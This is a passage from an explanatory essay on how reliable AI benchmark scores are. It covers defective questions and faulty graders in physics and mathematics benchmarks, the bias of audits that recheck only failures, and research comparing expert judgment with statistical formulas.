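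Some benchmark errors are just as plain. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. The reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the reference answer must be wrong. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. Another question, from PRISM-Physics, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and gives three possible times, but no distance or speed. The model replied that there wasn't enough information, and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

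Three of the six benchmarks (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) took their questions from existing exercises and exams or were of similar difficulty. The reviewers examined 152 failures on these three and attributed 91 to the grader, 57 to the question or its reference answer, and four to the model. On HLE-Physics, whose questions experts wrote from scratch, they attributed eight of the 98 failures they examined to the model.

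Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After the corrections, they scored 90.2% and 89.9%.

### What deleting questions does to a score

After the review, Ansari and colleagues tested the models again. They deleted the defective questions from HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks above, and repaired questions where they could in the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (a set of problems in condensed matter theory).

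Deleting questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not the questions were defective. The last column of the table shows how high each benchmark score could rise from deletion alone, assuming that all of GPT-5.6-Sol's original correct answers were on questions that survived and that nothing else changed. On HLE-Physics, the model originally scored 47.28% on 202 questions, which is about 95.5 correct answers. Only 116 questions survived, so the same number of correct answers would give a score of 82%.

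| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Most that dropping questions alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 18% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 42% |

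Deletion could account for only a few points of the rise on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, so most of it must have come from replacing a grader that couldn't recognise equivalent expressions. On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, deletion could account for the whole rise.

The HLE-Physics figure needs the most care, because the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. In a separate run, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the reviewers examined the 98 it never got right. They threw out 86 of them. The remaining 116 questions include 104 that the model had already passed and only 12 that it had failed, so a high score on them is expected, and the 31-point rise is not independent evidence that the model is good at physics. The original 47% was about right if the 86 deleted questions were sound, but 79% is much closer if they were defective. The new score is not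 evidence either way, so which figure to trust depends on whether the reviewers judged those questions correctly.

There are reasons to think they mostly did. Some of the defects, like the negative ratio, are easy to confirm. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong, so a high rate of defects in the physics part (86 of 202, or 43%) is not implausible. Ansari and colleagues also point out that the model had solved many of the deleted questions correctly and the reference answers were wrong.

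The appendices give some reasons for doubt. Physics doctoral students reviewed the failures on these four benchmarks. They saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which could have swayed them. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third review then settled. In 34 of those cases the disagreement matters less, because neither student blamed the model and they differed only on whether the grader or the question was at fault. On HLE-Physics, though, 13 of the 24 disagreements were about whether the question was defective or the model was wrong.

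If the third review wrongly deleted all 13 of those questions, putting them back as failures would lower the corrected score from 79% to about 71%. The score would fall to 60% only if about 36 of the 86 deleted questions were sound. So the original score probably understated the model's ability by a lot, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 78.7%.

### Repairing the questions instead

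CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because specialists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had done on them. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and excluded one. The same grader marked the answers both before and after these changes. Excluding one question can raise the score by about one point at most, so nearly all of the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% must come from the repairs, apart from random variation between runs.

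One of the repaired questions asks which of four statements about a standard model of magnetism are true. The reference answer was the first and third, while GPT-5.6-Sol chose the first and second. The reviewer found that the answer depended on details the question left out, including the number of dimensions, so neither answer was clearly right. Once the question included those details, the first three statements were true, and GPT-5.6-Sol chose all three.

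Repairing a question to make it clearer may also make it easier. Ansari and colleagues say that their repairs did not simplify the physics, but they acknowledge that the repairs required judgment and that the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Each question had only one reviewer. A further test would be to give the original and repaired versions to separate groups of physicists. If the repairs raised the physicists' scores as much as the model's, missing information would explain the model's lower score on the original questions better than anything peculiar to the model.

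The CritPt result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Specialists reviewed 56 of its 70 challenges and found 21 defective, of which they repaired 19 and excluded two. A typical defective question required an energy but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, though the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. But the repairs explain little of the rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The model scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 challenges, whereas its published score implies at most 40% on them.

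The marking or the way the model was run must account for most of that gap. CritPt's official answers are secret, so each reviewer derived a new reference answer, which nobody outside the benchmark can check against the official one. Ansari and colleagues suspect the original evaluation was wrong, since they had found so many grader errors elsewhere. That is plausible, but they had no question-by-question marks to confirm it. The reviewers were also allowed to use AI tools, which might have led some of them to make the same mistakes as the model.

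A separate correction gives some support. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Ansari and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. This isn't a fully independent check, because Anthropic was testing its own model and used another of its models as the grader, but a second group of experts also found many defective questions.

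These audits suggest that even long expert review doesn't guarantee a sound question. Before them, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, described CritPt's low scores as "reflecting the benchmark's difficulty". That was a natural reading, because experts had spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge.

Some failures remained after all the corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol got 45 of the 462 questions across the six corrected benchmarks right no more than once in four attempts. In one, it correctly worked out three quantities as 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals every time, although the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. In another, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they land. The rule applies to the fragments' positions at a single instant, but they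 can land at different times. For someone who doubts that the model understands mechanics, the exploding projectile is better evidence than the original 32% on CritPt, because it shows the model recalling a principle without checking whether it applies.

### Problems with unpublished answers

A month later, another group of physicists, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), found errors in their own reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day. Many of the problems change something in a published calculation, such as the number of dimensions, so that the old answer is no longer right. This is similar to the altered-condition check recommended for high scores, and some of the weaker systems failed it. On a problem that moved a calculation from five dimensions to four,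 two of them used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding tool, solved 49 of the 50 problems (98%) with web access and 46 without it. These figures come from a single run, and with only 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Astra's score was initially lower, at nearly 90%. The researchers showed Astra the experts' solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's response attributed the mistakes to the experts. The researchers took the disputed solutions back to the experts, who found subtle errors in them. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted writing one of the wrong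 answers and now uses Astra to check old papers for errors.

A model should not be able to raise its score just by arguing persuasively, but here it had to convince the people who wrote the answers, and they had good reason to defend them. Their admissions are better evidence than the verdict of an outside reviewer who has read only the model's side.

Chandra and colleagues do not report a similar check of the problems Astra passed. This matters less than it does for HLE-Physics, because nearly all the answers are numbers that nobody could easily guess. When a model and an expert work separately and arrive at the same long decimal, they are probably both right. They could still share a mistake if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature. Some experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers weren't entirely independent of the model's. Two of the prompts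 did not fully specify a convention, so the researchers accepted every convention the models had used.

None of this shows that Astra can do physics research independently. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. In their experience, current systems are poor at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when one proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and could not fully solve any of them. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and it solved 14.0%. That low score means something different from the others in this section because no person had solved those problems either.

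### The corrections to FrontierMath

Mathematics benchmarks have had the same trouble. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI, began with 350 very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. The hardest 50 form Tier 4. A January 2026 changelog entry on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. It also records that a public sample problem was misstated and that several models had been correctly answering the problem as written.

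These turned out to be a small part of the problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

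Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. As with CMT-Benchmark, deleting problems can't explain much of the rise, because about 97% of them remained. The old scores therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well but were a poor measure of how good each model was.

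### Checking passes as well as failures

An audit that reviews only failures is one-sided. Experts can change a fail to a pass or delete the question, but they never change a pass to a fail, so the score can only rise. The four Ansari audits that began from failures were one-sided, and so was the correction of TheoPhysEval, as far as Chandra and colleagues report. Such audits are common. For example, in the same system card, Anthropic describes reviewing its model's failures on a programming benchmark and finding valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected.

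Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test for an infection, because they often have to compare it with an older test that also makes mistakes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect standard. It advises against running a third test only on the samples where the first two disagree, because this shortcut gives biased results. The shortcut misses samples where the first two tests agree but are both wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration also gives special attention to this practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

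Some medical researchers are careful not to revise results after rechecking only the disputed cases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 disagreements between a new test and an older one. A third test matched the new one in 55 of them, but the researchers changed no results because the third test had been run only on disputed samples.

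Passes on AI benchmarks can be faulty too. Only 20 of CMT-Benchmark's original 50 questions were sound, and getting all 20 right would have given GPT-5.6-Sol a score of 40%. It scored 61%, so on an average attempt it must have got credit for at least ten defective questions. Some of that credit was probably deserved, because a model can guess a missing assumption correctly. But an audit of failures alone would have missed the defects in those questions.

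A two-sided audit draws random samples from both the passes and the failures. It could work as follows.

1. Give each question to two experts without the reference answer, the model's answer or the mark. They decide whether it has a single answer and outline how they would find it. (The reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark also had to outline an approach before reading the reference solution.)

2. Show them the model's answer and the reference answer in random order, without saying which is which. They decide whether the two are equivalent and, if not, which is correct.

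3. Repair defective questions where possible, and test the model again on the repaired versions. Delete a question only when no repair is defensible.

4. Publish how often the experts disagreed, along with the number of questions repaired and deleted.

5. Scale the results back up to the whole benchmark, since passes and failures were sampled at different rates.

For example, suppose a model passes 240 of 400 questions, a score of 60%, and experts check 50 passes and 50 failures.

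| Experts' verdict | Of 50 passes | Of 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 43 | 15 |
| Model wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Question unusable | 5 | 15 |

Each checked pass represents 4.8 questions and each checked failure 3.2, so the model was right on about 254 (43 × 4.8 + 15 × 3.2) of the 328 usable questions, or 78%. Checking only the failures and assuming that every pass was sound would have given 82%. The sampling error on the 78% estimate is about six points either way, so comparing two models with close scores would need larger samples. The questions for such a comparison should also be drawn without regard to which model failed them, because otherwise the audit will tend to delete one model's failures and leave its rivals' in place.

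The two wrong passes are worth checking because a model that reproduces a wrong, hard-to-guess reference answer may well have seen it in training. The same audit can therefore show that part of a score is too low and part is too high.

One expert could check ten passes and ten failures in an afternoon. That sample is too small to correct the score, but large enough to show whether the benchmark has a serious problem. If a third of the questions in each group were defective, the chance of drawing twenty sound ones would be about 3 in 10,000.

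## What comparisons of experts with formulas have found

Even after an audit has corrected a score, someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to an expert's impression. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for about a century. They choose cases whose outcomes will become known, such as college applicants or prisoners seeking parole, and compare experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formulas have usually done at least as well. This would be a reason to trust benchmarks more than experts only if a benchmark score is the same kind of thing as these formulas.

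### The main studies

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected the early comparisons. In one, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 University of Minnesota students by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation that researchers had worked out on earlier students. Five counsellors, four with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview.

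Psychologists measure the accuracy of such predictions by their validity, the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. It is 0 if the predictions are no guide to the outcomes and 1 if the two rise exactly in step. The clerk's validity was 0.45 for the men and 0.70 for the women. The counsellors' was 0.35 and 0.69, so the interviews and extra tests did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

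Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Meehl's conclusion was cautious. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Readers could seldom tell how skilled the experts were, and some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same cases the formulas were predicting.

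Much larger reviews followed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its strictest sample, which contained 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), formulas did better in 52% of those comparisons, experts did better in 10%, and the rest were close.

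*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered hiring and university admissions, which neither review had included, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question, and many had more information than the formula used.

| Outcome | Validity of formulas | Validity of experts |
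|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results of job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The advantage is large for job performance, but the evidence is not equally strong for every outcome. For two of the five outcomes, the advantage disappeared when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit their original samples too closely. The experts' result in the bottom row is based on only 161 students, and in one of that row's samples, of 38 students, the teachers outperformed the formula by 0.74 to 0.54.

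*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the most lopsided result, from a study of parole in Pennsylvania. An official interviewed each prisoner, rated the risk of future crime and made a recommendation. The parole board followed the recommendation in all but one of its 743 decisions. It released 85% of the prisoners, and about a quarter of those failed within a year, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. The best of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with these outcomes. A formula reached 0.22 using only three facts that the interviewers also had: the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year. The formula still predicted poorly, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

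Nobody saw what the refused prisoners would have done, so if the interviewers correctly picked out the worst risks, those successes are missing from the data. This can explain only a little of the low correlation. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the board refused exactly the 15% of prisoners with the worst ratings, leaving them out would shrink the correlation by about a fifth, so the figure for all prisoners would be roughly 0.075.

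Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) reported that two thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews of criminal risk assessment dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious limitations. Many had used legal decisions as a stand-in for experts' predictions. A newer meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), included only direct comparisons, from 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. Scored checklists again predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did, and the result held after allowing for weaknesses in the studies.

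### Where doctors held their own

Medical diagnosis is the main exception. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies in which doctors and a published diagnostic rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. In 36 of the 46 comparisons from these studies, doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases, though in nine of the 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in only two, both times by sending more healthy people for tests.

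The results of comparisons like these depend heavily on the rule's cut-off. In a study of 607 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, doctors judged 73% to be at low risk, and 6.3% of those turned out to have a clot. With a strict cut-off, a standard scoring rule classed only 54% as low-risk, of whom 4.0% had a clot. With a looser cut-off, it classed 74% as low-risk, of whom 5.5% had a clot, which is close to the doctors' results. Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to catch one clot, a judgment that doesn't follow from accuracy figures. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* argues that even if formulas predict better, requiring doctors to follow a guideline doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

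The doctors also had help that the parole interviewers lacked. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they had filled in a standard form about the patient before giving their opinion, so much of the data collection was already mechanical. The form often contained the same items as the rule. The doctors had also examined the patient and could have noticed things that the form left out.

When experts have more information than a formula, a win for the experts is hard to interpret because, as Dawes and colleagues point out, the extra information may be the whole reason for it. They add that a formula that wins with less information than the expert must be combining the information better. In one intensive-care study, for example, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their survival better than a scoring system did, but a later version of the system outperformed such judgments.

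Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies they found as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. The most common problem, however, would tend to make the rules look better than they are, so poor research is unlikely to explain why the doctors did well. Diagnosis may also suit experts better than parole does because doctors often learn within days whether they were right, which is one of the conditions for skilled intuition.

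### Why formulas win

Experts often notice the right things and then combine them badly. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues summarise, pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated nine features of each and gave an overall rating of severity. The disease was fatal at the time, and the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. Meehl's book contains a similar case, in which skilled readers of interview records rated individual factors. A crude index of those ratings had a validity of 0.52 on new cases, while the readers' own overall predictions had none.

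Recht argues that formulas win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them reoffend. Someone who gives each prisoner a 30% chance has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and no other single figure does better. An expert who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, without knowing which ones will reoffend, has an error of 0.25. To beat the flat 30%, the expert has to know something that isn't in the file. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict that he will stay home.

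The same argument works in general. Suppose cases are grouped by their data x, and a share q of the cases in a group have the outcome. If every case in the group gets the prediction p, the group's average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best prediction is therefore always a past or future frequency, and a formula is well suited to looking up frequencies.

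This proof is about the best possible rule with hindsight. Nobody knows q in advance, so a real formula has to estimate it from earlier cases. There are rarely enough of these, since even twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million different files. Researchers therefore use simple formulas that add up weighted facts, and only a trial can show whether such a formula beats a good expert. The proof also needs the conditions that Recht lists: a small number of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past.

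### Replacing experts with models of themselves

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from a personality questionnaire whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict that person's judgments as closely as possible, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the equations were slightly more accurate than the clinicians. Psychologists call this technique bootstrapping a judge.

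The lens model shows how an imitation can be better than the original. It treats the judge as someone looking at an outcome through a set of cues. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give its equation:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The terms below are defined with an example in which a physicist reads a file of test results on each of sixty AI systems and predicts how many of a laboratory's problems each one will solve.

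- r_a is the physicist's validity, the correlation between the predictions and the number of problems solved.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the number solved and the best weighted sum of the test results.
- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the physicist's predictions and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G is the knowledge match, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the physicist gives the tests roughly the right weights.
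- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the physicist sees something real that no weighted sum contains.

Suppose that G is 0.9, R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.75 and C is zero. The physicist's validity is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The equation that imitates the physicist has the same G but is perfectly consistent, so its R_s is 1 and its validity is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best possible weighted sum would reach 0.70. The physicist falls 0.23 short of that, 0.07 because the weights are slightly wrong and 0.16 because the physicist applies them inconsistently.

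The physicist might have good reasons to depart from the usual weights, but with these figures the departures would do more good than harm only if C were above 0.33. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, citing Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment*, which analysed 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers.

The gain from bootstrapping depends on who the judge is. Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 52 tasks and found that the models beat the people in 42 of them, by an average of 0.07 in validity. For novices, mostly students, the gain was 0.12. For experts it was only 0.03, with a margin of error that includes zero, and in four weather-forecasting tasks it was zero. Correcting for measurement error made the overall gain look bigger, but this was possible for only some of the tasks. The effect Goldberg found seems to be real but small for experts, and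 the 0.16 in the example above would be unusually large.

### Equal weights

If uneven weighting causes most of the judges' errors, the exact weights may matter less than one would think. Robyn Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) by comparing judges with four kinds of formula. The first imitated the judges. The second used random weights but counted each cue in the correct direction. The third put all the cues on the same scale and added them up. The fourth used weights fitted to real outcomes, with an adjustment for how well they would do on new cases.

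| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

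Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows, because the researchers had only about a hundred students to fit those weights on and some of the fit was luck. For the psychiatric diagnoses, which had more data, the fitted weights were clearly better. Random weights also did surprisingly well, which suggests that a model of a judge succeeds mostly by correctly separating good signs from bad ones, rather than by capturing the judge's wisdom.

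This is because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar results. If two cues have a correlation of 0.5, a sum that counts one of them twice has a correlation of 0.98 with a plain sum. Long before computers, the sociologist Ernest Burgess used this when he counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were favourable. Recht recounts that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

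Equal weighting also helps reconcile the failures of experts with experiments in which people judge well by quick rules of thumb, an apparent conflict that *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) finds hard to resolve. A rule of thumb that someone applies the same way every time is a mechanical rule, and even a very crude one can evidently do well. Judgment tends to lose to formulas when it weighs the same evidence differently from one case to the next.

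### Whether a benchmark score is such a formula

A benchmark score is an input to a prediction, like the aptitude scores in the Minnesota study. Each student had an aptitude score calculated by a fixed procedure, but the formula compared with the counsellors was an equation that predicted the student's grade from that score and the student's school rank. Researchers had worked out the equation from the grades of earlier students. Usually nobody has worked out such an equation for a benchmark score, so although the score itself comes from a formula, the finding that formulas predict better than experts does not show that the score is a better guide than an expert.

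So when the head of a laboratory sees that a model scored 71% and concludes that it will be useful, the prediction is still informal, because they decided in their head what 71% means for the laboratory's work. They have used their own intuition about the score in place of a physicist's intuition about the model.

A website's index of a dozen benchmarks is closer to a real formula because it combines evidence by a fixed rule, and Dawes's results suggest that a plain average is a reasonable rule. But Dawes could check the averages against students' grades. An index that nobody has compared with any outcome has no known validity, and it may well measure the wrong things consistently.

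The populations also differ. A college can use an equation from last year's students because this year's are much like them. Kuncel and colleagues reject the objection that jobs change too fast for formulas, because studies of what managers do have found much the same components for decades. They add that a weighted sum keeps working when the correct weights change, unless a good sign becomes a bad one, and they say the literature has never recorded such a reversal. Both defences are weaker for AI models, because the models change within months and a cue can plausibly change direction. For example, if a new model does far better on an old public benchmark than on fresh questions of the same difficulty, the high score is a sign that it has seen the answers.

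Formulas go out of date even in slower fields. Recht notes that technology companies constantly refit their prediction systems to keep them accurate, whereas some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Dawes and colleagues answer critics who call formulas rigid by pointing out that formulas can be refitted, and ask how many clinical psychologists check on their patients years later to see whether a diagnosis was right.

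### How well scores predict performance in use

The direct evidence on benchmarks is thin, but it shows that scores can differ greatly from performance in real work. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned earlier, counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had people who maintain such projects review repairs that AI systems had written between 2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that these maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a project would accept 70% of the repairs. The rejected repairs were not necessarily worthless, because the AI systems had no chance to revise them in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would.

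The gap was wider in a medical experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. Three language models, all now obsolete, read descriptions of medical problems and named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the same problems to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom could consult one of the models. Those who did named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without a model. Newer models would probably do better, but the failures arose in conversation, when people left out symptoms or didn't take up a good suggestion, and a benchmark of complete, well-written cases can't measure such failures for any model.

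These studies show that scores can badly overstate how well a system will do in use, but not that they rank systems wrongly. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing repairs, the model with the higher score is still the better one. Similarly, when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, all the scores changed but the order stayed similar. A benchmark can therefore be more useful for choosing between two models than for deciding whether either is good enough.

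Even for ranking, a benchmark is least useful when the models are hardest to choose between. Suppose that across all models, old and new, the score has a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness in a laboratory, but the laboratory will consider only the leading models, whose scores might be a quarter as spread out. By the standard formula for a restricted range, the correlation within that group is (0.8 × 0.25)/√(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²), or about 0.32. The benchmark is no worse than before, but much of the original correlation came from separating strong models from weak ones, and the laboratory has already excluded the weak ones.

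### What carries over to judging AI

The case for combining evidence by a fixed rule carries over to AI systems because people weigh evidence inconsistently, largely regardless of what they are judging. A physicist who gives a clever derivation great weight on Monday and hardly any on Thursday will lose accuracy whether the subject is a student or a chatbot. Anyone with several pieces of evidence about a model can therefore set the weights before seeing which model the evidence favours. Equal weights are a sensible start, provided that all items are on the same scale and higher scores on each indicate more understanding. If there are reasons to count one item more, Kuncel and colleagues suggest asking several experts for weights and averaging them.

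The evidence gives no reason to exclude experts' judgments from a formula. The formula for Hodgkin's disease used pathologists' ratings as inputs, and Dawes and colleagues would include even a general impression, so that its value could be "discovered rather than simply hypothesized". A formula for judging whether an AI system understands can likewise include both a benchmark score and a physicist's rating of how well the system handles altered problems.

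Letting people adjust a formula's total is riskier. In one experiment, participants picked which of two baseball players had won an award, and the researchers told them that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed this rule less often, and neither group did as well as always choosing the player from the higher-placed team. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested such adjustments in only a few settings.

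To validate such a sum, a laboratory needs many cases with known outcomes. It can get them from the hundreds of tasks it gives a model, since it will never have hundreds of comparable AI models to learn from. Before using each answer, a physicist could record how closely the problem resembles a textbook one, whether the model gives the same answer three times, and how convincing the derivation looks. The laboratory would later record whether the answer was correct. After two hundred tasks, it could compare an equal-weight sum of these cues with the physicist's own verdicts to see which better predicted the correct answers.

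After replacing a model, the laboratory has to check the sum again. With fifty fresh tasks, it could estimate a success rate of around 80% to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious change. A laboratory with fewer tasks could also use other laboratories' results. Dawes and colleagues describe a study that predicted students' results at 82 law schools from test scores and earlier grades. Weights between a school's own and the average for all schools generally predicted better than either.

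## Checking whether an expert's intuition can be trusted

Parole interviewers predicted far worse than a simple formula, while doctors diagnosing blood clots did about as well as one. Before relying on an expert's verdict about an AI system, it helps to know which group the expert resembles. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists from opposing camps, worked out how to tell. Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent, and Kahneman ran experiments in which quick judgments often failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree but ended up largely agreeing.

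### How intuition becomes skilled

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, which supplies the answer. By one estimate, a chess master has stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and so can think of a good move without searching through the alternatives.

Klein's fire commanders worked in a similar way. His team expected them to choose between two plans, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem.

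Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So an expert who can't explain a judgment may still be right, and asking about particular cases may bring out the reasons.

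An intuition can be skilled only if the setting contains cues that are reliably related to outcomes (a high-validity environment) and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The outcomes can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets pay off over time. Nobody can learn to predict the price of a single share this way, because if public information predicted the price, traders would already have acted on it.

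Kahneman and Klein help explain why formulas beat experts so often. They say most comparisons of the two came from settings with weak cues, which people find hard to detect and use consistently. Where strong cues exist, people usually find them if they get enough practice and feedback.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

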